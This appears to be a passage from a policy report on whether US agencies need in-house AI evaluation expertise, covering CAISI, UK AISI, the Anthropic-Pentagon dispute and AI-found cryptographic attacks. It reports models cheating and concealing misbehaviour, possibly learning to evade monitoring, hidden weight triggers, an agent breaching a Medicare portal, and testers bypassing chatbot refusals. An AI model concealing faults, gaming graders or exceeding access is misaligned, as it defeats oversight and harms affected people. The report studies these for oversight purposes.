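| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
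| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek's model nearly matched the American ones on well-known public tests but fell far behind on PortBench and the abstract puzzles, whose questions are not public. By DeepSeek's figures, it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months. An agency that relied on DeepSeek's report would have overestimated the model, and would have needed private tests to discover the error.

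CAISI combined the benchmarks using a method that examiners use to compare students. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that each extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The calculation treats ability as a single quantity, which is a strong simplification for models that do much better at mathematics than at hacking.

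Testing a model with open weights still takes care. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covered another Chinese model, whose weights the center had downloaded from a public website. The model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower when the testers left out a prompt that the developer had published. CAISI did not remove the model's built-in refusals, although anyone with the weights can do so. It tried to get around the safeguards only by prompting, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound. In these evaluations, the weights mainly gave CAISI a private copy to prompt. An intelligence agency that wanted to know what a hostile group could do with GLM-5.2 would have to fine-tune it.

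A capable team can also work fast. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later, before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the network once in ten attempts. If one in ten is the true rate, a team making ten attempts would see no success about 35 percent of the time, and might have told its government that the model could not complete the network. The early assessment was less complete, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests that UK AISI and CAISI could run. They therefore based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark and gave it a wider margin of error.

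American policy makes this skill more important. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reports that in August 2026 the White House told major developers its voluntary testing program would not include open-weight models. On the same day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. An agency may therefore get an open-weight model no earlier than everyone else, and nobody can recall the copies after release. Early testing would matter more for these models than for closed ones, which a company can still restrict or correct after release. Without early access, an agency depends on having people ready to start work on the day of release.

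### What experience of training adds

A good testing team can do the work described so far. The strong claim, that an agency needs people who can train models, rests largely on tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by doing a job and cannot fully write down. An engineer who has watched many training runs go wrong may recognize from a few odd answers that a model learned to please its graders instead of solving the problem. The engineer may also notice when a company's explanation is implausible. Some of this knowledge is secret rather than tacit. IFP points out that competition leads companies to keep much of what they know about frontier models to themselves, and that what becomes public circulates mainly among experts. To get either kind of knowledge, an agency has to hire someone who has it or persuade a company to share it.

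In the ARC-AGI-3 and GLM-5.2 evaluations, the testers needed a fact from the developer, but once they had it they did not need to know how to train the model. The ARC-AGI-3 case looks like evidence for the strong claim because the company that had trained the model worked out why it was scoring badly. But the remedy was two settings, and ARC Prize, which doesn't build frontier models, now reports results with and without them. CAISI likewise raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by copying a prompt.

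Whether training has taught a model to hide its faults is a better example of a question that testing alone may not settle. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior in fairly obvious ways, and METR took some comfort from this because OpenAI had noticed and reported the behavior. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, which might have taught it to disguise its intentions. If a later model misbehaves much less, testers may be unable to tell from its behavior whether it has improved or has learned to evade monitoring. METR argues that a traditional pre-release test cannot answer this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

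An agency with that access would need someone to read the training records, work out what behavior the company had rewarded, and notice if the rewards also favored concealment. A skilled tester who had never trained a model this way could well miss that. This work takes knowledge of training, but it supports only a modest version of the strong claim. Someone who has trained small models with the same methods might be able to read the records, and even a veteran of frontier training could do little without the records.

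Forecasting gives the strong claim some further support. Testers can forecast by extending a trend. UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. But the trend also depends on the setup. For models of the past year, it was about 60 percent steeper when UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. CAISI's estimate that Chinese models trail by eight months is also a kind of forecast, though a rough one. Mythos Preview first completed "The Last Ones" in spring 2026, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed it by late July, though less reliably.

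A person who understands training might forecast better than a tester with a good trend line, by spotting that a new method is about to break the trend or that a developer lacks the chips to keep up with it. No published comparison shows that this happens. Such a person also needs information about what the companies are doing. Developers warned the NSA about mathematics that could help break codes, and an NSA engineer who had trained models but heard nothing from the companies would probably not have anticipated it.

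### Trusting a model the government cannot build

The main arguments against the strong claim are cost and obsolescence. Training a frontier model costs far more than testing one, and an agency that hires people to do it must either pay for large training runs or let their skills go stale. Testers' knowledge also goes out of date. Anyone who learned in 2024 that extra tokens rarely matter would be badly wrong today. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones", the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. But testers get fresh practice with each new model, at little cost to the agency, while an engineer who left an AI company two years ago can't keep up their training skills by testing its products. Short postings from industry could keep knowledge of training more current than permanent jobs would, though they bring conflicts of interest.

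Nguyen goes further in his part of the commentary by Nguyen and Horowitz, arguing that the government can learn to trust AI that it cannot build. He calls this "assured intelligence". The government would set terms in its contracts, above all that a company may not disable, degrade or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. It would buy from several rivals so that no single company has too much leverage over it. It would require models to be reliable, cope with unexpected conditions, follow the commander's intent, and remain controllable when they drift. Nguyen concedes that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it", and he would have the government pay for its own means of checking all this.

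Testers can do much of this without help from people who train models. If an agency runs a model on its own servers, a technician can compare digital fingerprints of the files to confirm that the weights have not changed. If the company hosts the model, testers can ask it the same private questions every week and look for a shift in the answers, though they could miss a small or well-hidden change. An agency can also limit how much it has to trust a model. Nguyen wants officials to monitor each system in use and to be able to cut it off immediately if it goes wrong. A commander can cut off a system without understanding what caused the problem.

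The argument is weakest where a model behaves well in every test but badly in rare conditions that nobody tested. Monitoring and a quick cut-off help if people can see the failure in time, as they might with a bad translation, but they help less when the model's work is hard to check. Because Nguyen's proposal relies on monitoring, METR's worry about models that learn to evade it applies directly. To address that worry, an agency would want at least occasional access to someone who understands training, and to the company's records, but it would not need a team that could build the model.

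### Whether AI agents lower the skill required

AI agents now do a good deal of research work, including much of the work in an evaluation. They can write the software for a practice network, try hundreds of prompts overnight, and set up a fine-tuning run that used to require a specialist engineer. A small agency team can therefore attempt tests that until recently required a large one. The best-documented example is reading transcripts. CAISI found that reading them all by hand can take too long to be practical and that spot checks may miss rare cheating, so it uses AI tools to search them. CAISI wrote about the subject again in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

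People who could do the job themselves, at least on a small scale, need to supervise the tools. UK AISI had to revise its AI monitor several times to cut false alarms, and then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. The monitor may still miss some cheating. A team that had never read a transcript would have had no examples to test the monitor on. Agents can also make an incompetent evaluation look professional. If nobody on the team has asked which attack matters or whether the token budget was large enough, an agent may produce a thousand runs, neat charts and narrow margins of error from a test that measures the wrong thing.

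So agents reduce the number of people an agency needs more than they reduce the skill it needs from its best people. They weaken the strong claim somewhat, since an agent can draw on published research to explain a training method to a tester who has never used it, although it is unlikely to have access to what companies keep secret. Agents also make the agency dependent on the companies whose models it is testing, because those companies make the most capable agents. A model might rate a closely related model too favorably or share its blind spots. An agency can have a rival company's model check the work, or run an open-weight model on its own servers and accept that it will be some months behind the most capable models.

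## Relying on the companies that build the models

An agency that wants to know what a frontier model can do has good reason to ask the company that built it. The company's researchers watched the model train, have the computing power to test it at length, and may already be using its successor. An agency's own testers start later, have a smaller budget, and work with whatever version the company gives them.

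Companies also have commercial reasons to help. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, gives some examples. In 2025 Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The company also briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before letting any outsider use it. Companies can be cleared for secret work too. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping it use and customize Mythos. An agency that can consult such engineers every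 day may see little reason to hire similar experts itself.

### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets a browser check that a website is genuine. NIST has been looking for signature schemes that could withstand a quantum computer, and one candidate, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found a much faster attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage fees.

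HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could use it in an attack, but they did not know whether HAWK's grid had one that could be found efficiently. Several copies of the model searched the published research and ran experiments. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it.

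For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) put the running time at about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. They withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported that September.

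The attack is good evidence that a company can be far ahead of outside experts, but weaker evidence that an agency needs the company's staff. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management, such as advising the model on how to keep track of ideas. Nothing in Anthropic's account of the work required knowing how to train the model. Anthropic's main advantage was that it had the model first. News reports cited in the California case say the NSA began using Mythos in April, so its mathematicians could probably have run the same search at a small cost for an intelligence service.

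Anthropic published a second result that day, on a version of AES, a very widely used cipher, weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. At first the model made no serious attempt and wrote that there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher changed the instructions and pressed it to look for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have reported that the model could not find such an attack.

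Nobody can run the AES attack, because it requires an impossibly large number of encrypted messages, so people can check it only by following the mathematics. The model found the attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The NSA employs cryptographers and may well be better than Anthropic at this kind of checking.

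### Three kinds of dependence

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave the US government advance copies of both papers. The government learned of the findings early because the company chose to share them. Agencies depend on companies for such knowledge, for the supply of models, and for the terms of use, and each kind of dependence has different remedies.

| Dependence | How it can hurt an agency | What reduces it |
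|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | It does not know what a model can do, or what a model has done | Its own testers; a duty on companies to report |
| Supply | It loses a model that its staff use every day | A tested replacement; a copy of the weights that it may keep using |
| Terms of use | The company forbids something the agency wants to do | Different contract terms; a vendor with fewer limits; legislation |

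In-house testers directly reduce an agency's dependence on AI companies only for knowledge about the models. They can help the agency switch suppliers faster by checking in advance whether a rival's model would do the job, but they can't make the rival sell it or make a company permit a use that its contract forbids.

An agency that holds a model's weights can keep running the model after the company stops selling it, provided the agency has the legal right and the computers. But newer models will soon overtake that copy. Holding the weights also does not change the terms of use. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its limits by technical means, but the contract still bound the Pentagon to them.

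### What companies know and agencies do not

Testers can't measure a model that a company hasn't shown them, or find out by testing what a company's model has done on somebody else's network. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

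The government went about three months without knowing that a company's software had broken into a government system, either because OpenAI noticed the breach late or because it reported it late. A team of model testers in Canberra would probably have made no difference. Better monitoring of the portal might have caught the intrusion, and a law could require companies to report such incidents within days. So even when the problem is what the government doesn't know, hiring testers is only part of the solution.

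Companies also lack some information about how their models perform in government use. The Pentagon's version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores or see how the Pentagon uses the model. If Claude mistranslates one kind of intercept, Anthropic will hear about it only if somebody in the government notices and is allowed to report it. The company's engineers may know more than anyone about how the model behaves in general, but if an agency relies on them to judge the model's performance on secret work, they will be doing so without having seen the evidence.

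### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

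That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, even though the designation would have labeled it a danger.

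Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said the two sides were "very close here".

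Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He told the Pentagon that the company based the limits on its understanding of how its models fail and was not second-guessing military operations.

The Pentagon held that the military decides how to use its tools within the law, and that no vendor should have a veto. Michael added that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there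 had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, which supports the government against Anthropic, argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no intention of sabotage. A commander planning an operation has to consider what a supplier could do as well as what it promises. But this is true of every company that hosts or updates a model for the military, so it is a better reason to write strict contracts with all of them than to single one out. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

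### Two rulings on the same model

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On August 27 the California court set aside the designation under the narrower law. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. It added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law on government supply chain security. The majority held that the law covers a company that manipulates how its product works, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered only deliberate and deceptive subversion.

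The rulings also dealt with different stages in a model's life. The California court considered the copy already running on the Pentagon's systems, and Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down that copy. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned with the next version. Anthropic shapes each new model through training, and the court reasoned that the military can't keep using systems "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, one of the majority, had made the same point at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that he thought AI would be totally different three months later. Both courts can be right about the technology, because a company that has no control over a model it has delivered may still have full control over its replacement.

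Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

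In-house testers could not have settled this dispute, but they could have improved the arguments. The government's whole rationale in the California case was a four-page memorandum, and the court found nothing in the record to explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss a hidden bias or a gradual change in a model. A strong testing team could have supplied that evidence, or told Michael that the fear was exaggerated. It could also have checked whether Claude was as unreliable for autonomous weapons as Amodei said, though proving him wrong would not have changed the contract.

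The designation may also make the Pentagon rely more on its own judgement. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. A vendor in that position has a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses in its model, which the Pentagon would then have to find itself.

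### How the NSA lost Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government itself interrupted the supply of two new models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Citing national security, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national inside or outside the country. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) noted that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

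The NSA was among the users affected. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some of the agency's analysts learned they would lose Mythos, though the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions. A US official cited in the report said the NSA's red teams had also lost access. They had been using Mythos to attack the government's internal networks and find weaknesses. They were authorized to use it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for selected organizations.

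About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He cited safeguards and progress in talks with Anthropic in a letter that the Washington Examiner obtained for *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* relayed a report that the permission covered more than 100 institutions, including government agencies. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the remaining export restrictions.

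The red teams were the kind of in-house experts an agency might hire to become less dependent, but their skill could not restore their access to the model. A copy of the weights on the NSA's own servers might have helped. People with US security clearances are citizens, so a copy that only they used would probably have fallen outside an order about foreign nationals. The agency would still have needed Anthropic's permission to hold it. A rival's model could also have helped, but in the first week only if the red teams had already tried it on the same work.

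### Whether an agency can check the vendor clause

A week before that order, Trump signed NSPM-11, which is meant to stop companies from disabling an AI system that the country's forces depend on, or altering it without approval. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can do either. Because this requirement covers companies and adversaries, it would not have protected the NSA from the Commerce Department.

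The White House backed the clause with a penalty. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency may grant a waiver of up to a year if it needs a company, for example to test that company's models or share intelligence about threats. The White House's push for agencies to buy from several vendors also makes them less dependent on any one vendor for supply.

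The word "capability" makes the clause stricter than a promise. A contract can forbid a company to switch off a model without removing its ability to do so, which depends mainly on where the model runs.

If the model runs on the agency's own servers, ordinary security engineers can do most of the checking without knowing much about AI. They can compare the files' fingerprints, confirm that no connection leads back to the company, and confirm that the software starts without the company's permission. If the company hosts the model, it can always turn the model off. The agency can write penalties into the contract and keep a second supplier ready, but neither step satisfies a clause requiring that the company be unable to turn the model off.

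New versions are harder to check. Anthropic can't patch a Claude model as it would ordinary software, so it trains a new model to replace the old one. Every file changes, which makes the earlier check useless. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude already test each new version, without Anthropic's supervision, before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers.

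An agency that compares two versions of a model needs someone who can interpret the results. Suppose the old version translates 94 percent of a sample of sentences correctly and the new one 90 percent. If the two versions were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten with a fresh random sample of 100 sentences for each version, and about once in fifty with 500 sentences each. An official who doesn't know this might accuse a company of degrading its model because of a few unlucky sentences, or might miss a real decline.

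Tests may also miss a deliberately hidden change, such as one that affects the model only when a particular phrase appears in its input. People who can examine the weights have a better chance of finding such a trigger, but they can't prove that none exists. An agency without its own experts can therefore verify the clause for a model that stays unchanged on the agency's servers, but it can't give informed approval to a new version without borrowing testers, who would need to see the secret work that the model will do.

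### Signs that reliance is failing

One warning sign officials can look for before a company withdraws a model is that nobody knows which systems use it. On March 2, three days after Trump's order, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A defense agency that had to identify its dependencies during a crisis would lose days before it could begin testing a replacement.

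Approvals that cite only the company's own test report are another warning sign, especially if the company also suggested which tests to run. A mission that stops when the company's engineers leave is also a warning sign. The company's engineers at the NSA may just be helping with an unfamiliar product, as suppliers often do. The arrangement becomes a problem if, a year later, no NSA employee can customize the model without them.

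The most serious sign of dependence on the companies is a result that nobody in government can reproduce. Anthropic published code for its attack on the smallest version of HAWK, so an agency with a large server could confirm it in an afternoon. But the AES result took the company's researchers nearly a month to check, and it did not threaten any system in use. If a company reports that its model has broken a cipher that protects military communications, officials may have only days to decide whether to replace the cipher. They will have to take the company's word unless the government has mathematicians who can follow the argument and testers who can run the model.

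## Relying on a civilian testing institute

An agency without its own testers doesn't have to rely on a developer's claims about a model if another part of government has tested it. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a civilian institute that does this testing for all departments. Developers voluntarily agree to give the institutes access to their models, often before release. Each institute shares its results with the developers and with the parts of government that need them.

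CAISI has agreements with at least five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Insurance Journal reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

### What a shared team offers

People who can elicit a model's full ability are scarce, and much of their work is the same for every agency. The NSA, the CIA and the Pentagon would all like to know whether a new model can take over a company's network, and one good answer would serve all three. If each ran its own test, the government would need three teams, and the developer would have to support three trials in the same few weeks. A shared team can also be large enough for its members to specialize, so that biologists, for example, don't have to build the practice networks used in hacking tests.

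CAISI is small, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people in Washington rate its technical talent among the city's strongest. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models. An intelligence service would probably struggle to recruit someone like him, especially if the job required a polygraph and a year's wait for a clearance.

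Companies also seem to trust the institute. According to CAISI, developers frequently give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards, which puts a company at real risk if a copy leaks. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House that the experts at NIST, CAISI's parent body, had become a trusted resource for America's top AI companies. He was defending CAISI at the time, but the companies' behavior supports his claim, since no law required any of the five to sign.

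Part of that trust may come from CAISI's lack of intelligence operations. The NSA protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. If its testers saw a model exploit an unknown flaw in common software, the agency would have a reason to keep the flaw secret and use it. Foreign customers may also dislike an American spy agency handling a model before they get it. CAISI can publish its methods and results for other researchers to check, whereas under the June executive order the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

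### Where a shared team falls short

CAISI can't compel developers to lend it models, and neither companies nor other officials are legally required to act on its findings. Transformer, whose main funder also pays for work on AI safety, argues that this has left CAISI with little influence. In June 2026, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's new model only days before a Commerce Department order led the company to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the tests hardly affected it.

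This weakness matters less to an agency than to the public. A general who wants to know whether a model is safe to use needs CAISI's result and can act on it without anyone's permission. The general has a problem only if the developer withholds the model from CAISI, because CAISI then has no result to share.

A civilian institute's limited knowledge of secret threats is a more serious problem for an agency. Before testing a model's hacking ability, a team has to choose which attack to test, and the best evidence of what hostile services are attempting is often classified. Some civilian testers may hold clearances, but they do not collect the intelligence and may not know what to ask for. A team that has never seen how a foreign service breaks into military networks could run an excellent test of an attack that the service does not use.

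Civilian testers are also likely to know little about an agency's missions. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at UK AISI trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax as a weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm of their own. Every department benefits from knowing whether such safeguards hold, but the test would not help an intelligence service decide whether the same chatbot can summarize a week of intercepts without leaving out important ones.

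A civilian institute can greatly help an agency that has to judge whether a new model is dangerous or assess a foreign model with published weights, as CAISI did when it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. The institute's scores can also help a buyer narrow the list of models. They help much less with approving a model for a classified system, because somebody has to attack the model in the agency's actual setup. After an incident, the institute could lend a capable investigator, who would still need a clearance, the logs, and someone to explain how the system was supposed to work.

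### How CAISI and UK AISI compare

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Yearly funding | $10 million from Congress; about $15 million with a loan | £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third as many as UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams |
| Power over developers | None | None |
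| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, often for versions with fewer safeguards | Voluntary agreements |
| Public reports on models | Mostly stopped in June 2026 | Continuing |

Published comparisons of the CAISI and UK AISI budgets disagree, mainly because they count American funding differently. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts UK AISI's funding at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. UK AISI gives its own funding as £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. The Associated Press counted the $10 million a year that CAISI is allotted, which gives a ratio of 8.6. Transformer also counted half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spreading over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating agencies' computer systems. That raises CAISI's total to $15 million and lowers the ratio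 to 5.7.

The higher figure is better for judging how much CAISI can do this year, and the lower one for judging what it can count on later. Even the $10 million is a maximum, because Congress appropriated "up to" that amount for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

UK AISI has more public results than CAISI. When developers release a model, they usually publish a document that describes its abilities and how it was tested. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, and none that CAISI did. This is good evidence that UK AISI finds flaws that developers take seriously, but weak evidence that CAISI doesn't. UK AISI has three times the staff, so it ought to find more, and CAISI may have privately reported flaws that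 the companies chose not to list or that the government did not want listed.

The British institute's funding and skill are of limited use without models to test. American companies make the best models, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, may withhold their new models from the institute.

### CAISI's year

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a respected former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court. Chris Fall replaced him. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center, according to a report in The Information cited in Reuters'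 *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

CAISI's three new agreements came in early May. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section describing them from its website without explanation.

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the government carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the story, said the instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

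The halt was partial. In July CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and joined UK AISI in assessing Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, so the government may have been more willing to publish the weaknesses of foreign products than of American ones. CAISI's work also reached the public through a partner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported in October that Scale AI had released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry.

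Fall resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director since then. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports on AI systems had stopped. In October Reuters relayed that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

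### What the year means for an agency that depends on CAISI

An agency that relied on CAISI's public reports would have lost most of them in June because of a decision that neither the agency nor CAISI made. Testing continued, so an agency with direct access to CAISI would have lost much less. Any agency that intends to use CAISI should therefore get a written agreement that covers full results, including transcripts, and a copy of the test software so that it can repeat the work if CAISI can't. It could also lend CAISI an employee for a year. All of this requires at least one or two people at the agency who can interpret a transcript.

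The changes of leadership are harder to guard against. None of the public accounts of Burns's removal suggests that his testing was at fault. The Commerce Department and the White House can replace CAISI's head, change whom its staff answer to or cut its budget for reasons unrelated to the defense agencies that rely on it, and those agencies have no say. Politics can also disrupt in-house teams, since the same president commands the Pentagon and the NSA, and an order about Anthropic can take a model away from in-house testers too. But an agency's director sets the in-house team's priorities and can defend its budget.

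People who follow CAISI disagree about the move toward the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the tech industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. An agency would be worse off with a softened report than with no report, because it might not know that the findings had been softened.

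Spot checks can catch a report that plays down a model's abilities. Suppose CAISI reports that a model solved 30 percent of a large set of hacking tasks. The agency picks 40 of those tasks at random and runs them in the same setup, and the model solves 20. If the true rate were 30 percent, fewer than one in a hundred such samples would give a result that high, so the agency should ask CAISI what happened. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the two tests using different versions of the model. A spot check costs far less than a full evaluation, but the agency needs access to the model and someone who can run the tests.

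### Whether the NSA or the Commerce Department should lead

Before the June executive order, spy agencies and the Commerce Department already disagreed about who should evaluate models, The Washington Post reported in May. Later that month, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reported that the White House seemed to want the intelligence community to lead, with the NSA possibly doing classified tests of models that developers offered.

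The final order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly in charge of the classified hacking benchmark and of the threshold for covered frontier models. The Wall Street Journal described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that some officials believe the order gives a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

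Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to get early access to models that people could use for hacking and cyberdefense, but he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. Budd, a Republican, took a similar position in his June letter. He called the NSA's expertise critical and asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the agency and publish its findings where possible. One reason he gave was that CAISI's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which a classified report could not have done.

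OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in early June and by August was asking policymakers to give the center more money and support. The company has worked with CAISI since 2024 and knows what to expect. OpenAI may also prefer a tester that cannot block a release, although the NSA has no formal power to do so either.

Sources disagree about whether the NSA or CAISI has the better testers. VandeHei wrote in December that only the NSA has the skill and staff to red-team the top models, but Transformer wrote in the summer that CAISI's people were among the best in Washington. They could both be right if CAISI has good people but too few, and the Associated Press reports that some have left. Neither account is based on a published comparison of the two teams' work.

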